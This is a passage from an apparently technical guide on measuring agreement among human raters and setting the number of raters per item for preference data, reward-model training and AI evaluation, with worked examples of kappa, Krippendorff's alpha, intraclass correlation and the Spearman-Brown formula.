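Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement the two raters would reach if each kept their own proportions of verdicts but assigned the verdicts to items at random. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

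Suppose two raters label 100 responses as safe or unsafe. Here are two possible outcomes with the same raw agreement:

| | Balanced verdicts | Mostly "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "safe" | 40 | 79 |
| Only rater 1 chooses "safe" | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater 2 chooses "safe" | 10 | 10 |
| Both raters choose "unsafe" | 40 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 80.4% |
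| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.02 |

When most ratings are "safe", each rater calls 89 of the 100 responses safe and 11 unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.89² + 0.11² = 80.4%. Both raters call the same response unsafe only once, about as often as expected by chance (11 × 11/100 = 1.2), so their 80% agreement is no evidence that they can recognise an unsafe response.

Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Suppose each of two raters labels 90% of safe responses and 90% of unsafe ones correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of responses whatever the mix, but kappa is 0.64 if half the responses are unsafe and 0.25 if 5% are. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* calls a low kappa alongside high agreement the "kappa paradox" and notes that it affects all measures of this type. A low kappa may mean only that the sample contained too few unsafe responses.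 Developers should therefore publish the counts with the kappa, and test raters on a sample with enough responses of the rarer kind.

For comparisons, kappa also depends on how the analyst codes the verdicts. Suppose a new model is clearly better than an old one, and two raters each prefer it in 90% of comparisons, with independent exceptions. They agree 82% of the time. If the analyst codes the verdicts as "new" and "old", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the display order was random and the analyst codes the verdicts by that order, as "first" and "second", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. The first coding treats the raters' shared preference for the new model as chance agreement, so kappa measures only whether they agree on the exceptions. Most preference data mixes many models in random order, so chance agreement is near 50%. On that assumption, and ignoring ties,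 the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

### When each item has different raters

Cohen's kappa is defined for two particular raters who have judged the same items. Under random assignment, Anna and Ben may judge one item and Carla and Dev the next, so there is no consistent "rater 1" whose proportion of votes in each category could go into the formula.

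Fleiss' kappa solves this by pooling all raters' verdicts to calculate chance agreement. It requires the same number of votes on every item, but the raters can differ from item to item. In the example where raters are unanimous on 40% of items, pairwise agreement is 60%. If each option gets half of all votes, chance agreement is 50%, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20.

Pooling also removes an oddity of Cohen's kappa, which can be higher when raters differ systematically in severity. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 responses, approving 45 and rejecting 25. If the 30 disagreements divide evenly, each rater approves 60 responses, and Cohen's kappa is 0.375. If rater 1 approves all 30 disputed responses and rater 2 rejects them, rater 1 approves 75 in total and rater 2 approves 45, and Cohen's kappa rises to 0.43. Fleiss' kappa is 0.375 in both cases. According to *Observer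 agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two such paradoxes, which concern the balance and symmetry of the raters' totals.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still. It allows the number of votes to vary between items, and it can give partial credit for near misses:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between votes on the same item, and De is the average disagreement between all pairs of votes in the data set. For scores, the disagreement between two votes is usually their squared difference. Suppose one response has scores of 2 and 3, another has 5, 5 and 6, and a third has a single 4. The third is excluded because it has no second score to compare. The average squared difference is 1 within the first response and 2/3 within the second. Weighting by the number of votes gives Do = (2 × 1 + 3 × 2/3)/5 = 0.8. Among all ten pairs of the five remaining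 scores, the average squared difference is De = 5.4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.8/5.4 = 0.85.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. With quadratic weights, the most common choice for preference data, a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

The measured agreement can depend heavily on the choice of coefficient. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, a study of a form for grading hospital documents, the marks for language and clarity had an alpha of 0.02 but a Gwet's AC2 of 0.88. AC2 is less sensitive to verdicts falling mostly on one side. The two figures may differ partly because nearly all the marks were high, so the raters gave similar marks that hardly separated better documents from worse ones. For a reward, the low figure is more relevant, because training depends on differences between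 responses.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder case. Three members of the team labelled why raters had disagreed about pairs of responses, and could give several reasons for each pair. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of reasons as agreement, was 0.59 for one data set and 0.58 for the other. Alpha, which also gave credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

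### The intraclass correlation for scores

For numerical scores, the standard measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates reliability directly as a share of variance. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, gives its general form as true variance divided by the sum of true variance and error variance. Versions of the ICC differ in what they count as error, and the right one depends on the design.

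In the running example, the variance is 0.30 for item quality, 0.20 for rater severity and 0.50 for the residual. The ICC for agreement counts severity as error:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50) = 0.30

The ICC for consistency leaves it out:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375

If each response goes to one randomly assigned rater, the reliability is 0.30, which is also the expected correlation between two randomly chosen raters' scores for the same response. Severity distorts the ranking in this case because a harsh rater lowers the scores of some responses and not others. If the same raters judge every response and only the ranking matters, severity has no effect because it shifts all responses equally, and the reliability of one rater's scores is 0.375.

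Even in a crossed design, the agreement version is the right one when a decision depends on the score itself. For example, a company that discards every response scoring below 3 will discard more of them if its rater is harsh.

Many projects fall between these designs because their items share only some raters. For these, ten Hove and colleagues recommend adding a fraction of the severity variance to the error of the consistency version. The fraction grows as items share fewer raters. In the running example, this gives a value between 0.30 and 0.375 for single scores. They also argue that analysts should almost never treat the raters as fixed, meaning as the only raters of interest. A developer normally wants to know what scores other raters from the same pool would give.

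Like kappa, the ICC depends on which items are rated. If the company removes the worst responses before anyone scores them, and the quality variance falls from 0.30 to 0.15, the agreement ICC drops to 0.15/0.85 = 0.18, even though the raters work as before.

### Estimating the variances from data

A developer has to estimate these variances from scores. The calculation is easiest for a crossed design, in which every rater has scored every response once. Here are three raters' scores for four responses:

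| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |

The method is analysis of variance, with the formulas that Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, set out for n items and k raters. The analyst calculates three "mean squares":

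- Items: square each response mean's distance from the overall mean, add up the squares, multiply by k and divide by n − 1. This gives 3 × 4/3 = 4.
- Raters: do the same with the rater means, but multiply by n and divide by k − 1. This gives 4 × 1.5/2 = 3.
- Residual: take the total of all squared distances from the overall mean (20), subtract the item part (12) and the rater part (6), and divide by (n − 1)(k − 1). This gives 2/6 = 0.33.

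The residual mean square is itself the estimate of the residual variance. The other two mean squares contain some residual variance, which the analyst subtracts:

quality variance = (4 − 0.33)/3 = 1.22

severity variance = (3 − 0.33)/4 = 0.67

The agreement ICC is then 1.22/2.22 = 0.55, and the consistency ICC is 1.22/1.56 = 0.79. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, along with the older one-way version, which is 0.50 here. If the values are nearly equal, the raters don't differ systematically. A consistency ICC well above the agreement ICC, as in this example, suggests that they do.

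Twelve scores are far too few for a real estimate, and the variance in rater severity is particularly hard to estimate precisely. The formulas of Mondal and colleagues imply that with three raters, the standard deviation of the estimated severity variance is about as large as the true variance, however many items the raters score. With 21 raters, it is about a third as large. A pilot study should therefore include more raters than the three or so that many projects use.

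If each rater scores only one response, the analyst can calculate only two mean squares, one between responses and one within them. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* gives the model for this case, in which a single error term replaces severity and residual. In the running example, the estimated error variance would be about 0.70, and the analyst could not use the scores to divide it into 0.20 for severity and 0.50 for residual. The developer would know the reliability of one random rater, 0.30, but not how much a crossed design would improve it.

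A design with partial overlap avoids this problem without requiring everyone to score everything. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) describes a pilot for a study of 600 videos. Six raters each score 20 of 60 randomly selected videos, so that every video gets two scores. Because most rater-video pairs have no score, the simple formulas no longer apply. The analyst instead fits a random-effects model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the variances that make the observed scores most probable. In the paper's simulations, this method did better than the two alternatives tested. It relies on the gaps being planned. If raters choose their own videos, whether a score is missing may depend on what it would have been, and the estimates can be wrong.

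### Agreement figures for preference data

Data sets of human preferences show fairly low agreement when all the votes are included. Zhang and colleagues worked with the data sets' creators to release the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where earlier releases had only combined labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected direct comparisons for the HelpSteer2 responses. All the figures below are kappas with quadratic weights:

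| Data | Votes per pair | What raters did | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Chose a response or a tie, and marked preferences as slight or significant | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | 3–5 | Scored each response from 1 to 5; the difference served as the preference | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, unfiltered | 3–5 | Chose a response on a six-step scale with no tie | 0.489 |
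| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | 3 most similar | The same, without pairs whose votes were far apart | 0.843 |

A weighted kappa of 0.268 means that the average squared difference between two raters' votes on the same pair is 73% of what it would be if the votes were shuffled among the pairs. Raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs by Zhang and colleagues' definition, which leaves out cases where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference.

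These projects' figures are hard to compare because they used different scales, and MultiPref also had different responses and raters. The gap between 0.389 and 0.489 may be partly due to the format. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is better, which makes the difference between their scores zero. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined votes still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases.

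Verbal labels for these numbers do not help much. Wang and colleagues call 0.489 "moderate" and 0.843 "strong", but the common cut-offs rest on convention. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that the label for a single data set can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, which lets researchers pick the coefficient that makes their procedure look best.

### How filtering raises agreement

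Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 because Wang and colleagues removed votes with the same filter as in HelpSteer3-Preference. The filter keeps a pair's three most similar votes if they lie within two points of each other, and otherwise drops the pair. For example, if the votes are −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the filter drops the pair. This step removed 10% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues then dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, and kappa rose to 0.878.

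Keeping only the three most similar of five raters' votes would produce high agreement even if the raters never looked at the responses. If each rater tossed a coin to choose between two responses, at least three of the five coins would land the same way. The three votes kept would therefore always agree, and their kappa would be 1.

The result is only slightly less extreme on the six-step scale. Suppose three raters each pick one of the values −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 at random. There are 6³ = 216 combinations, and in 60 of them the votes lie within two points of each other. In 54 of these 60, all three votes have the same sign. The average squared difference is 1.47 between votes on the same pair and 8.6 between votes from different pairs, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 1.47/8.6 = 0.83. Dropping the six combinations whose average rounds to zero raises it to 0.86. The real data gave 0.843 and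 0.878, only slightly higher than random voting.

HelpSteer2-Preference's raters were certainly not voting at random. Their kappa was 0.489 before filtering, and the filter removed only 10% of pairs, compared with the 72% it would remove if three raters voted at random. The filtered kappa adds almost nothing to this evidence, because it measures agreement only among the votes left after others were discarded for disagreeing. The same caution applies to the original HelpSteer2, which used a similar filter and had a kappa of 0.791 for its helpfulness scores.

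Developers can still have good reasons to filter training data. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid training on pairs for which they couldn't confidently estimate a preference. But a new rater from the same pool would disagree with the others about as often as the agreement figure from before filtering implies, so developers should report that figure and the share of votes and pairs they removed.

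### Consistency within one rater

Some disagreement between raters arises because individual raters are inconsistent over time. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* distinguishes agreement among different raters from intra-rater reliability, the agreement of one rater's repeated judgements. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, judgements were consistent in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Those originally rated "much better" held up more often (34 of 46, or 73.9%) than those rated "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 58.6%).

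With so few cases, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 percentage points for slight preferences and ±13 for strong ones, so the 15-point gap could be due to chance. A real gap is still plausible, since a close call is easier to reverse. The study trained and tested its reward model on only the strong preferences, 291 of its 821 judgements. This is another form of filtering, and the model's accuracy is likely to be higher on those pairs than it would be on all of them.

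Repeat judgements also help explain why raters disagree. If two people had the same settled views and slipped independently at the same rate, they would agree with each other exactly as often as each would agree with themselves. So if raters agree with each other about as often as with themselves, slips can account for nearly all the disagreement. If they agree with each other much less often, they probably differ in severity, in how they read the instructions or in what they want. The comparison is valid only if both figures come from the same kind of task.

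### Clearer instructions

Developers can raise agreement without discarding votes by telling raters more precisely what to judge. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test set for AI judges of responses to images. Three experts judged each example in the categories without ready-made labels. In pilot rounds, some of them marked responses down over ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The revised instructions told raters to look for major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as major. The share of unanimous verdicts on whether a response was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons of two responses rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

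Unanimity of 0.61 and 0.75 corresponds to pairwise agreement of 74% and 83%. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and the new instructions may have changed how often raters called a response correct. If the share of "correct" verdicts had risen from 60% to 80%, for instance, Fleiss' kappa would have moved only from 0.46 to 0.48. The share could also have fallen, because the raters now had to count omissions as well. Yasunaga and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the share before and after the instructions changed.

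The instructions also changed what the raters were judging. Raters who ignore minor errors agree more easily, but their verdicts no longer reflect those errors. That is reasonable for testing whether AI judges notice serious mistakes, but a developer who wants to reward careful detail would lose part of what the reward should measure.

### Raters can agree and be wrong

None of these coefficients compares raters' judgements with a correct answer. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that researchers use "validity" when comparing a rater with a gold standard and "reliability" when comparing raters with each other. Suppose two raters choose between two verdicts, and each is right on 80% of items. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the items. If they share a misconception and get the same items wrong, they agree on 100%. A developer who chose raters by their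 agreement would prefer the second pair, although its raters are no more accurate and the second rater's vote adds no information.

For factual questions, a developer can detect when raters agree on a wrong answer by mixing in items with known answers. Preferences have no answer key, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many votes don't express a real preference. The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, had to pick a winner unless both responses were too bad to compare. Raters with no preference might all choose the longer response, and their agreement would look like a shared preference. Asking them again three days later wouldn't reveal this either, because raters who always choose the longer response would choose it again.

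## Deciding how many raters judge each item

Each extra rater makes an item's score more reliable, but adds less reliability than the previous one and costs the same. Coyne lists the number of annotators among the decisions every pipeline designer must make, and notes that technical reports often justify such decisions only partly or not at all. A developer who has measured agreement in a pilot study can calculate how much each further rater would improve reliability.

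### The reliability of an average

Suppose n raters, drawn at random from a large pool for each response, score it, and the developer takes the mean. As in the earlier example with two raters, only the error variance (severity plus residual) shrinks. The variances of n independent errors add up to n times that of one rater, and taking the mean divides this total by n², which leaves 1/n of one rater's error variance. In the running example, one score has a quality variance of 0.30 and an error variance of 0.70, so the reliability of the mean is:

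0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/n)

If r is the reliability of a single rating, the same calculation gives the general form:

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how a test's reliability changes with its length. Here, raters take the place of test questions. The table applies the formula to the running example, with r = 0.30 if each response has its own random raters and r = 0.375 if the same raters score every response and only the ranking matters.

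| Raters per response | Random raters for each response | Same raters for every response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

With random raters, the second rater adds 0.16 to the reliability and the eleventh adds 0.01. A developer with a target can solve the formula for n:

n = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

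A reliability of 0.80 takes 9.3 raters, which means 10 in practice, and 0.90 takes 21.

The formula can also roughly estimate the reliability of published preference data, because a kappa with quadratic weights is close to an intraclass correlation. MultiPref's weighted kappa of 0.268 implies a reliability of about 0.59 for the mean of its four votes, and reaching 0.80 would take 11 votes per pair. HelpSteer2-Preference, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 before filtering, would need five votes per pair to reach 0.80.

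These predictions assume that the additional raters are as good as the first ones and that their errors are independent. Adding careless raters to a careful panel can lower its reliability. Errors in repeated runs of one AI judge aren't independent, so ten runs don't count as ten raters.

### Majorities

For votes with a correct answer, the counterpart of reliability is the chance that the majority is right. Suppose each of three raters is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. For any odd number of raters, the calculation adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half are right:

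| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 61% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

Majority voting improves accuracy most when each rater is moderately accurate. Raters who are right 90% of the time leave few errors to correct, and raters who are right 55% of the time make too many errors for a few votes to correct. If each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

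If the label is the majority vote and ties are broken at random, adding a second rater to one, or a fourth to three, doesn't make the label more accurate. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time will both be right on 49% of items and split on 42%. Random tie-breaking gets half of the splits right, so the label is right 70% of the time, the same as with one rater. The fourth vote still helps if the developer uses the proportion of votes instead of the majority.

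The calculation assumes that raters err independently and that the 70% applies to every item. Suppose instead that raters are right 90% of the time on easy items and 50% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is right on 99% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, or 75% overall rather than 84%. Extra votes correct fewer mistakes because most of the mistakes are on the hard items. Misconceptions that all raters share have the same effect.

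Most preference data has no answer key, so a developer can measure how often raters agree but not how often they are right. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and raters are equally accurate and err independently, each rater was right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 93% of the time. Both accuracy estimates are too high if the raters shared errors, and they mean little for pairs on which people want different things.

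### What reliability buys when choosing the best response

A common use of a score is to generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the company in the running example generates 16 responses, and that quality and errors both follow normal distributions. The highest of 16 normal values lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Only part of the winner's lead is real, because a response can also come first through lucky errors. On average, the real part is the reliability R times the lead, which works out as:

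expected gain in quality = 1.77 × √(0.30 × R)

| Raters per response | Average lead of the winning score | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Perfect scores | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With one rater, the winning response scores 1.77 points above average, but its true quality is only 0.53 points above average. Reporting the winning scores as evidence of progress would overstate the improvement more than threefold. With five raters, the true gain is 83% of what perfect scores would achieve, and going from five raters to ten adds only 0.07 points.

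The company could also use extra ratings to score more responses. With 80 ratings in total, the expected gain is 0.73 from scoring 80 responses once each, 0.80 from scoring 40 twice, 0.81 from scoring 20 four times, 0.80 from scoring 16 five times and 0.70 from scoring 8 ten times. Anything from two to five ratings per response is about equally good here, as long as generating more responses costs almost nothing.

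### A fixed budget for comparing systems

The balance is different when the developer wants the average quality of a whole system and the individual responses don't matter. With N responses and K ratings of each, all from different random raters, the system's mean score has an error variance of:

0.30/N + 0.70/(N × K)

The second term depends only on the total number of ratings, N × K, while the first shrinks only if the developer adds responses. If new responses are free, one rating per response is therefore always best for estimating an average. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.032 with one rating per response, 0.047 with five and 0.061 with ten.

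New items often cost money, because somebody has to write the prompt, remove personal data or find a source for checking the facts. If an item costs as much as c ratings, the best number of ratings per item is about √(c × 0.70/0.30). At c = 4 this is about 3, and the developer spends 25% less than with single ratings to get the same precision.

Riley and colleagues compared translation studies in which one professional rated each document with studies in which two did. The total number of ratings was the same, so the studies with two ratings per document covered half as many documents. The researchers drew new documents for every simulated study, because on a fixed set of documents, studies with double ratings would have looked more stable just because they shared more individual ratings. Single ratings gave more stable rankings of the translation systems in both language pairs, and the researchers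 recommend one rating per item.

They had only three ratings of each document, so they could not test larger numbers. They also caution that the recommendation is about how to rank systems and may apply less to raters who aren't experts. To score a single segment of text, usually one sentence, a developer may need far more ratings. They cite 2015 work in which Graham and colleagues concluded that a good correlation with the true scores required at least 15 ratings by crowdworkers.

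### Studies that favour many raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, recommend the opposite. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, they found that, with a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could detect differences between models better than collecting fewer ratings for each of more items.

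They used simulations, because hardly any data sets have both many items and many ratings of each. They first fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including toxicity ratings of social media comments. They then used these distributions to simulate ratings by a human panel and outputs of two models. Model A's outputs came from the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's came from a slightly distorted version, so A was better by construction. Finally, they checked how many items and ratings a significance test needed to detect the difference at the usual 5% level.

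The results depended on how performance was measured. One measure was the mean absolute error, the distance between a model's average output and the average human rating on each item, averaged over all items. On this measure, even a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. Another measure counted the items on which model A came closer to the human average than model B, and for this measure adding items helped more than adding raters.

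An example shows why the absolute error needs so many raters. Suppose that in the running example, model A predicts every response's average score in the pool exactly, and model B is 0.3 points too high every time. If the developer compares the predictions with a single rating per response, which typically differs from the pool's average by more than half a point, A's mean absolute error is 0.67 and B's is 0.71, a difference of 0.04. With five ratings per response the difference is 0.09, and with 25 it is 0.17. The difference would reach the true 0.30 only with an unlimited number of ratings per response. Using more responses makes the estimate of 0.04 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.30.

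The two groups disagree largely because they estimated different things. Riley and colleagues estimated each system's mean score, in which errors in single ratings cancel out. Homan and colleagues estimated how far a model is from the human average on each item. Errors don't cancel out in that measure because it drops the sign of each difference before averaging.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to ratings in categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". It tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 ratings per item. For each of its data sets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a general audience, Korn and Welty (2026) suggest as a rule of thumb that developers add items to find out whether a model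 matches the majority verdict, and add raters to capture the range of opinion.

In these simulations, each model produced as many outputs per item as there were human ratings. A design with 100 human ratings per item also had 100 outputs from each of the two models, so part of the benefit came from averaging out the models' randomness. The results therefore don't show how much a developer would gain by adding human raters alone.

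### When raters judge many items

Both sets of simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, most raters judge many items, often in shared batches, so their ratings aren't independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the budget.

The researchers used the bootstrap, a method that simulates new studies by drawing repeatedly from existing data. In the toxicity data, the same raters had judged all 20 comments in a batch. The simpler version of the bootstrap drew comments at random and then drew ratings separately for each comment, so it did not account for one person having judged several comments. The multi-level version drew whole batches first, then comments within each batch, then raters who had worked on that batch. As before, the researchers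 looked for the smallest budget at which a test could distinguish a good model from one with some of its outputs replaced at random.

| Toxicity data | Ratings needed, batches ignored | Ratings needed, batches modelled | Best number per item, ignored → modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority verdict | 500 | 2,500 | 1 → 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 9 → 20 |

For accuracy, the required number of ratings rose fivefold, from 500 to 2,500, once the bootstrap included the batches, but one rating per comment remained the best allocation. With a smaller difference between the models, the requirement rose from 1,000 to 5,000. These ratios are approximate because the study tried only a few totals. In the first case, 250 ratings were too few and 500 were enough without the batches, while 1,000 were too few and 2,500 were enough with them, so the true increase could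 be anywhere between twofold and tenfold.

The figure of 20 ratings per comment is also uncertain, because each comment had only five real ratings and the simulation reached 20 by drawing the same people's ratings several times. Twenty different people would give more varied opinions.

The rule that accuracy calls for more items didn't hold in the other two data sets. For DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations in which all 123 raters judged every conversation for safety, the best number of ratings per item for accuracy was 40. For D3code, a set of texts that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness, it was 100. A likely reason is that a single rating is less reliable in these two sets. The distributions that *Forest vs Tree* fitted to the same data imply a reliability of about 0.27 for one toxicity rating, but only about 0.10 for one rating in either of the other sets. At 0.10,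 a single vote is a poor guide to what the majority thinks. A developer should therefore estimate r before relying on a general rule.

### Votes for training a reward model

Training a reward model, unlike evaluating one, doesn't require finding the right label for each pair from that pair's votes alone, because the model pools votes across similar items. Suppose a pool of raters prefers the shorter answer 70% of the time on average, and that this share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. A developer who collects one vote on each of 1,000 prompts can estimate the average with a standard error of 1.4 points. Five votes on each of 200 prompts cost the same but give a standard error of 1.9 points. Single votes are enough for learning an average tendency, and they cover more topics.

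Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, compared labelling each example several times with labelling more examples once, for training classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. They note that test sets need accurate labels, but that a classifier may learn more from many noisy labels than from a third as many cleaner ones. In simulations with 12 real data sets, they trained each classifier on a fixed number of labels, some of them wrong. When the raters were right only 55% of the time, repeated labels worked better on five data sets, all with 100 or more features per example, and single labels worked better on the other seven.

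They identify three conditions under which repeated labels help more. The first is that the classifier is flexible enough to memorise wrong labels. The second is that raters are moderately accurate, which makes repeated labels more useful for the same reason it makes majority votes more useful. The third is that the budget is small, because a classifier with enough data can learn the right pattern despite the errors. In one simulation with raters who were right 75% of the time, repeated labels were better up to a budget of about 60,000 labels, and single labels were better beyond that.

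A reward model is a large neural network and can easily memorise wrong labels, which favours collecting several votes per item, but preference data sets often contain tens of thousands of votes, which favours collecting only one. The simulations used much simpler classifiers, so the figure of 60,000 isn't enough to decide between the two for reward models.

Two other experiments favour repeated labels. In *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), a neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits from noisy labels. Training on majority votes was faster than training on every label individually, and peak accuracy was similar or better. However, the set of images was fixed and the network went through it several times, so the experiment gives little evidence about the value of collecting new items. *ActiveLab* (2023) studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to label next.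 Letting the algorithm request repeat labels gave accuracy equal to or better than labelling only new examples, and it appeared vital when more than 20% of the labels were wrong. Preference data may be close to that level, since the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponded to a slip in about one vote out of five.

*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows that training on all the separate votes works better than reducing each item's votes to a majority first, if the model fits the data well.

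### Evidence from preference data

None of these experiments trained a reward model on human preferences. The most direct test would train two reward models on the same total number of votes, one with a single vote per pair and the other with several, and compare them on new pairs. No one seems to have published such a test.

The closest evidence concerns label quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million pairs with unchecked labels to the training data brought almost no improvement. It also compares three ways for people to check labels, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks. The average rose by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also saw notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and by 3.2 points under the full procedure, which included search engines and AI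 assistants for checking facts and code.

Each method used a different subset of the data, and models trained on the three subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The subset alone could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain, but the 3.2-point gain is much too large for that. The larger gain suggests that a developer who can pay for more work on each pair should consider paying one rater to check it properly before paying several for quick opinions. But the experiment didn't vary the number of votes per pair, so it can't show which is the better use of the money.

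A researcher could use MultiPref to test directly whether it is better to collect more votes per pair or to label more pairs. *ResponseRank* kept 9,846 of MultiPref's pairs after removing long texts, so one reward model could be trained on single votes for about 9,800 pairs and another on all four votes for about 2,450 pairs. The subsets should preserve a realistic number of votes per rater. *ResponseRank* did this by including all of a rater's sampled comparisons together, because picking comparisons individually could have left some raters with only one.

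### Setting the number in practice

The developer should start with a pilot on a random sample of items, using the same instructions and rater pool as the main project, and keep every vote. With three random raters per item, the pilot needs about 160 items to estimate a single-rater reliability (r) of 0.30 to within 0.10 either way. Even then, r could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40, so reaching a reliability of 0.80 for the combined judgement could take between 6 and 16 raters per item.

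The next step is to estimate the variances and apply the formula that matches the purpose:

- To compare the average quality of systems, one rating per item is usually best, unless items are expensive.
- To choose between individual responses or label a test set, the developer needs the Spearman–Brown formula or the majority calculation, and often three to ten raters.
- To train a reward model, single votes on many items are a reasonable default if raters are fairly accurate. Collecting five votes on a random tenth of the items raises the cost by 40% and shows how far raters disagree.

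If raters also share batches, the developer should simulate the study with the batches included before setting the total budget, as Pandita and colleagues did for the toxicity data.

For majority labels, a small version of Khetan and Oh's adaptive scheme saves money. Every item gets three votes, and those with a two-to-one split get two more. Three matching votes are already a majority of five, so the labels are the same as if every item had received five votes. If raters choose the better response 70% of the time, the scheme takes an average of 4.3 votes per item. Lin and colleagues save more by stopping as soon as one answer has three votes, which lowers the average to 3.9.

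Stopping early leaves the majority labels unchanged but distorts the vote shares. In the example with three votes and then two more, a response that 70% of the pool prefers gets an average vote share of 73%, because some items stop at three to nothing when a fourth or fifth rater would have disagreed. The developer should therefore calculate agreement and vote shares from the first three votes, which every item received.

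The distortion can affect the labels too if the developer keeps adding votes until a clear winner appears. Suppose the pool is evenly divided between two responses, and the developer counts a lead of four votes as a clear preference. If ten raters vote on every item, such a lead appears by chance on 34% of items. If the developer instead stops as soon as the lead reaches four, with a limit of ten votes, it appears on 45%. Homan and colleagues try to avoid this problem, known as optional stopping, by calculating in advance how much data a study needs.

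A project can also give some items more raters than others without biasing its results, if it records each item's chance of being chosen. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) derive rules for choosing which comparisons to send to raters so that a limited budget gives the narrowest confidence intervals for a ranking of models. Their estimates correct for the unequal chances, but only if every comparison had some chance of being chosen. A developer who sends only the disputed items to extra raters breaks this condition, but can restore it by also sending a small random share of the unanimous ones.

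## Keeping every vote or reducing them to one label

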